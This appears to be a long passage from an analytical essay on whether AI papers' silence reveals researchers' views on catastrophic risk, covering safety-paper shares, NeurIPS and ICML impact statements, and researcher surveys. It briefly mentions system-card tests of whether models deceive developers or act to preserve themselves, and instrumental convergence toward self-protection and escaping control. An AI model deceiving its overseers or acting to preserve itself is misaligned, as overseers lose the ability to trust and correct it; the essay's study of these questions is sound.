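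Grouping papers by shared references can add to the bias. It could exclude a paper by a sceptical economist who cites other economists and none of the standard works on existential risk. Jehn and colleagues guarded against this by checking the excluded documents by hand and restoring a few. A team coding positions would need to do the same, and to search for other phrases such as "loss of control" and "AI hype". Even then, it would learn only how people who write about the danger disagree about it. The literature on such risks amounts to around 150 documents a year for all hazards combined, compared with roughly 300,000 English-language articles a year on AI.

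### Papers that experts select

Experts can also choose the safety papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from a map that groups research papers by their citations. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which trains a system to work out what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. They used keywords to find 42 clusters, then read samples of titles and abstracts and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers.

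The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A typical example is a sticker that makes an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya also found a cluster on the risks and future of AI, but they put it in an appendix because they were studying technical research. A study of positions on catastrophic risk would have started with that cluster.

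Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) selected far fewer papers for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and kept the 80 that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of these, 31 were about improving training from human feedback and 19 about interpretability. Three studied whether AI systems seek power, and none studied control.

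A team could read 80 papers in full, which would solve many of the problems with coding from abstracts. But if reviewers choose papers for their relevance to large-scale risk, a finding that these papers take the risk seriously will partly reflect how they were chosen. Small collections are also sensitive to mistakes. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version after faulty code excluded some relevant papers.

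### Safety's share of company research

Delaney and colleagues collected only safety papers, so their figures don't show how much of the companies' research concerns safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) give a closer estimate in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, from five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). When they divided credit for each paper in proportion to its authors' affiliations, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

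The 16% mostly reflects Google's papers, because Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, had 969 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. Strauss and colleagues don't give a separate safety share for any of the three companies. They found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Jehn and colleagues searched, so they collected them from Anthropic's website.

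For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The estimated share of safety work fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

The decline at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that the company publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched. Titles are weak evidence, and a short blog post counted as much as a long paper. The comparison between companies is also uncertain, because the error ranges overlap or nearly do. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show that it neglects chatbot safety.

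More generally, companies keep much of their best capabilities research secret. If a company publishes 10 of its 100 capabilities projects and 15 of its 20 safety projects, safety makes up 17% of its projects but 60% of its papers. Companies also withhold some safety research, since it can help competitors or attackers, but safety's share of a leading company's papers probably still overstates its share of the company's research effort.

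### Why the shares differ

| Count | What qualifies | Denominator | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad safety, including bias and explainability | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| ETO, newer data | Same | about 1.84 million English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | about 3% (derived) |
| Three-conference count | Safety of advanced AI and misalignment | 55,794 accepted papers | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
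| Silva | Safety of highly capable AI | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Stanford HAI | Keywords for security and safety | about 15,900 papers at six conferences | 2025 | about 4% (derived) |
| Stanford HAI | Keywords for responsible AI | Papers at each of four general conferences | 2025 | about 8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers from five companies | 2020–March 2025 | 16% |
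| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers from six universities | 2020–March 2025 | 12% |

The 4% for security and safety comes from dividing Stanford HAI's 641 papers by Silva's totals for the same six conferences.

ETO uses a much broader definition of safety than the three-conference count, yet finds that a smaller share of papers concern safety. Its newer data contain about 24 times as many safety papers but about 33 times as many papers overall. Most of the additional papers come from areas such as medical imaging or industrial robotics, where researchers have less reason to write about safety.

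The years matter at least as much, because the conference total includes 2025 and 2026, when safety papers were most common. Without those two years, the total falls to 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, below ETO's 3% for the same period. So the broad definition gives the larger share when the years match, even with all the medical and robotics papers in the denominator.

The company figures are high for similar reasons. Strauss and colleagues counted only research on generative AI, where safety and reliability are common concerns. In ETO's data, which cover every kind of AI research, about 8% of Google's articles and 7% of Microsoft's concern safety.

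### What a small share means

These percentages measure how much researchers work on safety, not what they believe about the risk. People choose research topics for many other reasons. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may still work on computer vision because that is where their training and funding are.

The share of papers on safety can grow even if concern about risk does not. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on training from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The method began as safety research, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and has become a standard part of building them.

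The shares give coders an idea of how many papers will take no position. In the climate study, 66% of abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. If every safety paper in the three-conference count took a position on catastrophic risk and no other paper did, about 96% of the corpus would still take none. The real figure could be lower only if enough papers on other subjects mention the danger in passing.

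## What AI papers say about the harms of their own work

Apparently nobody has published a count of how many capabilities papers in a large sample mention catastrophic risk. Several teams have measured how often AI researchers write about any kind of harm that their own work might do.

### A hundred influential papers

Birhane and colleagues coded 100 papers for values, choosing the most cited from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Nearly all are probably capabilities papers, since safety made up only 0.3% of papers at the leading conferences in 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rated its treatment of possible harm on a four-point scale.

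| Treatment of possible harm | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mention | 98 |
| Mention without discussion | 1 |
| Discussion | 1 |
| Discussion that deepens understanding of the harm | 0 |

A paper would have reached the top step just by discussing harm in as much detail as authors usually give to the technical implications of their work, even if the raters found the discussion unconvincing. The two papers that mentioned harm discussed it mostly in the abstract. Authors might acknowledge "possible unwanted social biases", for example, without checking whether their own model had any. The 98 papers that didn't mention harm included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, all of which had dangers that other researchers had already studied. None of these papers' authors explained why they left harm out.

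Catastrophe is one kind of harm, so at most two of the 100 papers can have mentioned it in the sections that the team read. This reasoning doesn't apply to later papers whose authors did write about harm.

Birhane and colleagues chose the 100 papers for their citations, because influential papers both reflect and shape a field's values. If the papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that mention any harm would be 0.2% to 7.0%, but that interval doesn't account for differences between highly cited papers and others. Half of the sampled years also come before deep learning dominated the field, and all of them come before NeurIPS first required authors to write about harm.

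Most authors didn't discuss benefits either. They mentioned no social need in 68 of the papers, and they rigorously connected their work to one in only four. Machine learning researchers were writing for each other, and they justified their projects by technical problems. But lack of space can't fully explain why they left out harms, because they mentioned a social need in 32 papers and a harm in only two.

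### When NeurIPS required authors to discuss harm

In 2020, NeurIPS told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. The official guidance was short, and authors who saw no relevant consequences could write that the requirement was not applicable.

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They judged that 185 (10%) had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The average statement was 169 words long. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

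To estimate how many authors wrote about harm, the team searched for synonyms of "negative", excluding negated uses, and found at least one in 80% of statements. They call the method a crude proxy. It can't distinguish harm to society from a technical drawback, and it can miss harms described in other words. The figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the 2% from the earlier papers, but the gap is far too wide for the difference in method to explain, so convention must be much of the reason the earlier papers rarely mentioned harm.

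Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, looked at what the authors wrote about. They put the papers in random order and read statements until new ones stopped adding new themes, which took 300. These were the types of impact they found:

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
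| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Ability to generalise | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

The shares combine benefits and harms, so the privacy share counts both authors who promised to protect personal data and authors who feared more surveillance. Nanayakkara and colleagues give no total for statements that discussed harm. Some authors listed only benefits, and some wrote that their work had no negative impacts. Others ended a positive statement with a short caveat, such as one team's remark that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses.

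Neither catastrophe nor loss of control is among the themes. The team reported themes that recurred often enough to form a group, and the smallest type of impact in their table covers 17 statements, so five or ten authors could have mentioned a catastrophe without producing a theme. If the team had looked for catastrophe and loss of control and found neither in 300 statements, the true share would very probably be below about 1%.

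The word counts by Ashurst and colleagues could miss even more mentions of catastrophic risk. They list the 30 most frequent words related to social impact, from "impact" down to "safety", which occurs 202 times. "Catastrophe" and "extinction" aren't on the list, but a word could occur 200 times, enough for one statement in ten, and still be left off. "Safety" is on the list, but authors also used it when discussing such things as self-driving cars. The dataset is public, so anyone could search it for references to catastrophe, but they would have to discard "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for a neural network losing old skills as it learns new ones.

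The wording of the NeurIPS requirement may also have led authors to leave out catastrophic risk. It asked about the consequences of each paper, while fears of catastrophe mostly concern what the field as a whole is building. One team that reconstructed three-dimensional bodies from images argued that its method only improved on existing abilities and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. Almost any author of a capabilities paper could write the same, including one who worries about the combined effect of such improvements.

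The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical implications. The statement was mainly about misuse, fairness and energy use. So even when a leading company wrote at length in 2020 about the harms of its most capable model, it focused on dangers other than loss of control.

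### From statements to checklists

In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed any negative effects on society. They could answer no without risking rejection for it. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of authors had written something of substance.

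The drop may be smaller than it looks. Authors no longer had to put the discussion under its own heading, so a search for fixed phrases could miss it. To check, the team read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of social impact, but this sample is too small to rule out that as many as a fifth of the rest contained one.

Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements, chosen at random. Although NeurIPS now asked specifically about harm, 36% of the authors also wrote about benefits, and some wrote only about benefits. In 14% of the statements, authors warned that people with bad intentions could misuse their work, usually for surveillance, fake news or deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). At least one team wrote that its work could help someone develop biochemical weapons, which is as close to catastrophe as any example in these studies.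 A coder using a codebook for the seriousness claim would still mark that team's paper as no-position unless the team added that the danger was serious or that someone should act on it. Only 11% of authors proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and 2% had carried one out.

Later checklists included examples of what authors might discuss. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) contains that year's NeurIPS question, with guidance that mentions disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security. ICML's 2024 guidelines gave disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples. An author could discuss a catastrophe under security or unintended uses, although none of the examples suggests doing so. A study of recent statements would therefore partly measure what the conferences had told authors to think about. But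 the prompts can't be the only reason authors chose these subjects, since authors in 2020 wrote mostly about similar harms with much less official guidance.

Some authors do go beyond the examples. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), a paper on language models that build up their own collections of tools, says in its checklist that the authors foresee no immediate harm. The same answer refers readers to a section on the future risks of such systems and on precautions for research into self-improving AI. A coder who read only the checklist would know that the authors had discussed these risks, but not how serious they considered them.

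The most recent figures come from *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), an analysis of the checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. Authors knew that the conference would publish their answers, but in more than half of the 1,809 main-track checklists they disregarded the question about the risks of their work. They complied more often with questions about whether others could reproduce their results. By 2025 language models were at the centre of the public argument about AI and catastrophe, so the researchers who work on them can't have skipped the question for lack of anything to discuss.

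### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML still requires a statement, but its 2026 call for papers lets authors copy a short one word for word if the consequences of their work are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning. The text reads, in part, that there are "many potential societal consequences" of the work, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to write, and warns that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

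In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024), who had co-written the studies of NeurIPS statements by Nanayakkara and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, recalled many statements that mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with any research on them. She thought this happened because authors have little incentive to be frank about the harm their work might do, they can't tell how reviewers will use what they write, and most have no training in the subject. She suggested having authors cite existing critical research on similar technology instead of writing from their own impressions.

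No one seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the ready-made text. Counting them would be easy because the wording hardly varies, but a simple search would include some papers whose authors hadn't chosen it. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents create their own tools, a skill it describes as central to self-improving agents. The preprint's "Impact Statement" section contains ICML's instructions to authors, unedited, with the sample text still in quotation marks. *Library Learning Doesn't* covers a similar subject but does discuss the risks of self-improving systems. Two papers can't show which approach is more common, but these do show that the subject of a capabilities paper is a poor guide to whether its authors will write about risk.

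A coder would find no position on catastrophic risk in the sample text. It neither affirms nor denies a danger, and "societal consequences" could be good or bad. Authors could use it honestly whether or not they are deeply worried about AI, since it concerns only what they feel they must highlight in one paper.

ICML also limits how far ahead authors have to look. In *Research Ethics*, ICML asks them to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but allows that the risks of general-purpose methods, when people apply them in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", may fall outside the scope of a paper and "need not be addressed comprehensively". A researcher who regards loss of control as speculative could take this as permission to leave it out. The rule is reasonable for a conference that doesn't want thousands of amateur forecasts, but it means that a coder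 can infer very little from a missing forecast.

Reviewers can press authors to write more about harm. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of them, about 5%, for ethical concerns. They then traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere.

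| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly a change in wording, such as a new discussion of harm | 153 |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 |

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. A paper's discussion of harm therefore depends partly on who reviewed it and when. Coders could reach different results for two versions of the same project even if its authors never changed their minds.

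### Why abstract coding would miss the statements

ICML asks authors to put impact statements at the end of the paper, just before the references, and NeurIPS authors in 2020 usually put theirs in the same place. EMNLP publishes its checklists as separate documents. Coders who saw only titles and abstracts, as the climate raters did, would give the same code to a paper with a thousand words on its dangers and to one with ICML's sample text. The abstract of *Tool-Genesis* doesn't mention harm, and it wouldn't need to even if the paper included a full impact statement.

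The same problem would affect a repeat of the study by Birhane and colleagues. Their raters stopped reading at the conclusion, so a repeat using the same method would miss any statement placed after it. Discussion of harms might appear almost as rare in a new sample of ICML papers as in the old one, even though every author now has to include a statement.

ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view, and exempts them from the impact statement because the paper itself should explain the impact. Their titles have to state the position, so a coder could often identify it from the title alone. But these papers are a special category because their authors chose to write about a position.

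Coding full texts would include the statements, but small error rates would then matter much more. The three-conference count of safety papers leaves 53,466 papers on other subjects. If 1% of those contained a remark about catastrophe, there would be about 535 such papers, compared with the 34 safety papers on governance, strategy and forecasting. At 0.1%, there would be about 53. The published studies can't distinguish between these rates, and a full-text count of positions could depend more on passing remarks in capabilities papers than on the papers that examine the risk in detail.

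### Company documents outside the corpus

The companies that build the strongest models write about catastrophic risk far more openly than most conference authors, but mostly in system cards and safety frameworks rather than conference papers. A system card is a report, published with a new model, on how the company tested it and what dangers it found. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities would lead the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is meant to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks with similar aims.

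Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of whether the models could help people make biological weapons, and of whether they would deceive their developers or act to preserve themselves. In 2020, OpenAI discussed GPT-3's harms in the research paper itself. If a company moves this discussion to a separate card, the corpus will not include it unless the coders also search company websites.

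Xia and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their preprint, *Tool-Genesis*, cites Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models and OpenAI's for GPT-5.2. A corpus that included preprints would contain *Tool-Genesis* and its unedited impact statement, but the two system cards would appear only in the paper's reference list.

Adding the companies' documents to the corpus would create new problems. A framework would probably count as an implied endorsement of the seriousness claim, while a card that only reports weak results on a weapons test would take no position. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to publish these documents, and staff may write them to carry out a policy they didn't choose. A company can also issue many cards under one framework, so coding each card as a separate paper could count the same policy a dozen times.

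## What silence in a paper reveals about its authors' views

Very few AI papers seem to mention catastrophe, even at conferences that ask authors about possible harm. This silence could mean that AI researchers aren't worried, because worried people would bring it up. It could also mean that they already accept the risk, since scientists leave out what everybody accepts, as Oreskes argued about climate science. Authors have at least five reasons to leave a claim out of a paper, and each would have other effects that someone could look for.

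| Reason for silence | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The authors consider the claim settled | Nearly all of them give the same answer when someone asks |
| The claim is off the paper's subject | The same people discuss it elsewhere, and papers on closer subjects mention it more often |
| The authors think the claim is false | They put the risk near zero when someone asks, and a few publish rebuttals |
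| The authors have never considered it | They don't know the basic arguments, and the wording of a question sways their answers |
| Mentioning it would cost them something | They admit more in private or anonymously, and speak up when the cost falls |

Subject matter explains a lot of the silence. At NeurIPS in 2020, theory authors were much more likely than application authors to opt out of discussing the consequences of their work. AI companies write about dangerous abilities in system cards, where the subject belongs, and much less in their conference papers. Silence for this reason reveals the least about belief, because a paper on faster matrix multiplication has no natural place to discuss human extinction, whatever its authors think of the danger.

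### The weight of one silent paper

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect of silence exactly. Call authors concerned if they accept the seriousness claim, that the risk is large enough to justify work now. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a paper's author is concerned. Suppose also that 99% of papers by concerned authors are silent about the risk, and 99.9% of papers by unconcerned authors. If the paper turns out to be silent, then

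P(concerned | silent) = (0.99 × 0.40) / (0.99 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.60) = 0.396 / 0.9954 = 39.8%.

The estimate falls by only about a fifth of a percentage point because the two groups are silent almost equally often. If they were silent equally often, it wouldn't change. If unconcerned authors spoke up more often than concerned ones, perhaps to complain about hype, silence would slightly raise the estimate, to 40.2% if the two rates were swapped.

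A mention of the risk is much stronger evidence than silence. Under the original rates, concerned authors mention it ten times as often as unconcerned ones, so a mention raises the estimate from 40% to 87%, even before the reader knows what the paper says about it. Silence can also be informative on topics where concerned authors would normally mention the risk. If only 40% of concerned authors left catastrophe out of a paper on AI governance, against 90% of unconcerned ones, a silent governance paper would lower the estimate from 40% to 23%.

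Reading more papers by the same person adds limited evidence, because the papers aren't independent. An author who leaves extinction out of one paper on image compression because it's irrelevant will leave it out of the next for the same reason. Fifty silent papers would lower the 40% to 30% if they were independent, so the actual drop is smaller.

Counting mentions across a whole corpus doesn't show how many authors are concerned either. If 40% of authors were concerned, then at the rates above, 0.46% of papers would mention the risk. But if both groups mentioned the risk half as often, the same 0.46% would mean that 91% of authors were concerned, and if they mentioned it twice as often, 14%. Nobody has measured these rates, so finding out how many authors are concerned requires asking them.

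### Asking the authors

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest survey with published results, from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that results from a 2024 survey were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared.

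The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two broader AI conferences or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). Only about 1% of that year's papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were about safety, so the survey mostly covers people whose papers are silent on catastrophic risk.

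Every respondent received a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median probability | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
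| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are only partly consistent. Respondents gave lower answers when the question set a time limit, as they should. But those asked about extinction through loss of control gave slightly higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance. The median doubled from 5% to 10% mainly because people favour round numbers, so a few more answers of 10% were enough to move it.

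The first question in the table produced the lowest share, although respondents had to assume that such powerful AI would exist, which should have raised their estimates. They also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to assign more to the milder ones. An answer to any of these questions is therefore a rough guide to what a person thinks, and a difference of a few points between surveys means little.

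The question with the 100-year limit is the closest to the claim that there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. About four in ten respondents accepted something like that claim. Coding their papers would reveal little of this, because few would state a probability.

The nearest evidence for the seriousness claim is that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey's definition of this research was broad and included work on making algorithms easier to interpret. Another question summarised computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce something nobody wanted. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in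 AI. 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked a different group, language-processing researchers, a differently worded question and found a lower figure. In that survey, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population responded. "Plausible" is also a stronger claim than "possible", so the 64% who disagreed may still have thought such a catastrophe possible.

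### A divided field

AI researchers' silence about catastrophe probably doesn't mean that they consider the matter settled, because their answers vary widely when they are asked about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question.

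Disbelief explains some of the silence but not most of it. On the question that everyone received, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Many of the other 42% would presumably call the danger too remote to mention, though someone who gives extinction a 2% chance is still far from rejecting the claim that the risk is serious.

A study that used language models to guess what silent authors think would find a consensus that doesn't exist among the authors. Kauk's main experiment put the same question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

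Opinions may also have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. The two questions are too different to measure any change, and people can want a slowdown because they fear job losses rather than catastrophe.

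### Whether worried researchers answered more often

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts survey and discussed effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to that movement, was one of the survey's two funders.

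The response rate was 15%, so if 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone the team reached could be anywhere from 7% to 92%, depending on how the rest would have answered. But the low figures require a very large response bias. For the true share to be 10%, worried researchers would have to have been eight times as likely to respond as the others (about 70% against 9%). If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 31%.

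A bias of eight to one is hard to believe, given how the team recruited people. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. Of those who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction had put sceptics off, more of them would have quit partway.

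Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for academics. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Researchers who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so a more representative sample might have shown slightly more concern. Respondents and non-respondents with similar backgrounds could still have different opinions.

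For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the general question to a strongly self-selected group, people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. The event took place more than two years after the AI Impacts survey and the wording differed a little, but the gap between their median and the researchers' is wide enough to make it unlikely that people with a special interest in extinction dominated the researchers' sample.

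AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". These people are very unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm.

But the same result makes the 5% harder to interpret, because someone who has never thought about a risk can still enter a number. AI Impacts argues that a person who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the 5% is a considered judgement. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody seems to have tested how much seeing such odds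 would change their estimates.

### How many have considered the question

Only 10% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought about them little. An appendix table shows 71% of the group that had thought more giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the next table, where that group's median is 5%. The difference between the groups may arise because thinking about the risk makes people worry, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

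Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly measured how well AI experts know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two thirds of respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

A third of respondents had either never heard of the AI alignment problem or only heard of it. 58% said the same of "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than the people in charge of them, and 63% said it of "instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves, whatever their main goals are. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, although it is central to many arguments that AI could escape human control.

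Someone who doesn't know a term may still have considered the idea. More than 40% of the same experts knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory, though many of them must use it in practice. 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least some of them accepted an example of instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

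Field found that people who knew more about safety concepts were less dismissive of the risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risk, and people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

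Some respondents also had mixed opinions. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. If one of them wrote a paper on the subject, coders could easily put it under endorsement or rejection, depending on which opinion appeared in the abstract.

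Field's sample is weaker evidence of how common concern is than the AI Impacts survey. Only about one in ten people responded, and the consent form told them that they would read about an "AI threat model or related material", so sceptics had more warning of the topic. But the safety researchers alone can't explain why 77% agreed with the statement. Even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too.

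### What researchers say outside their papers

In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Pretraining is capabilities research, the kind that produces papers without a position on catastrophe.

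Other researchers then gave numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes a Google DeepMind research scientist who also gave at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% in an interview, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, his figure supports the likelihood claim but is not an overall probability.

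These people gave their estimates in posts, interviews and remarks to reporters, which people coding research papers would never see. Sceptics do the same, and Field cites posts on X for both ends of the range, a 99% estimate by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one below 1% by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Such cases show that a researcher can hold a strong view and leave it out of technical papers, but not how many researchers do so, because reporters are much more likely to quote someone who says 50% than someone who says 0.5%.

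Coxon also claimed that speaking openly has negative consequences for those who do it. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account of former colleagues, but many people did speak up when they could do so together, as one would expect if candour had such consequences. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

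The statement could equally reflect growing worry during a year of very fast progress, or just that someone had written a text to sign. The consequences of speaking openly can also silence either side. An author may leave out a fear of extinction because reviewers could find it unscientific, while an employee of a company that warns about extinction may not admit to finding the idea absurd. If a paper doesn't mention extinction, coders can't tell which of these views its author was hiding, or whether the author was hiding anything.

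### The missing check

When climate researchers asked authors to rate their own papers, the authors often rated a paper as endorsing human-caused warming even though its abstract took no position. Most AI papers also take no position on catastrophic risk, but their authors' estimates of its probability range from 0% to 70%. Silence therefore does not support the conclusion that the field is unconcerned or that it agrees.

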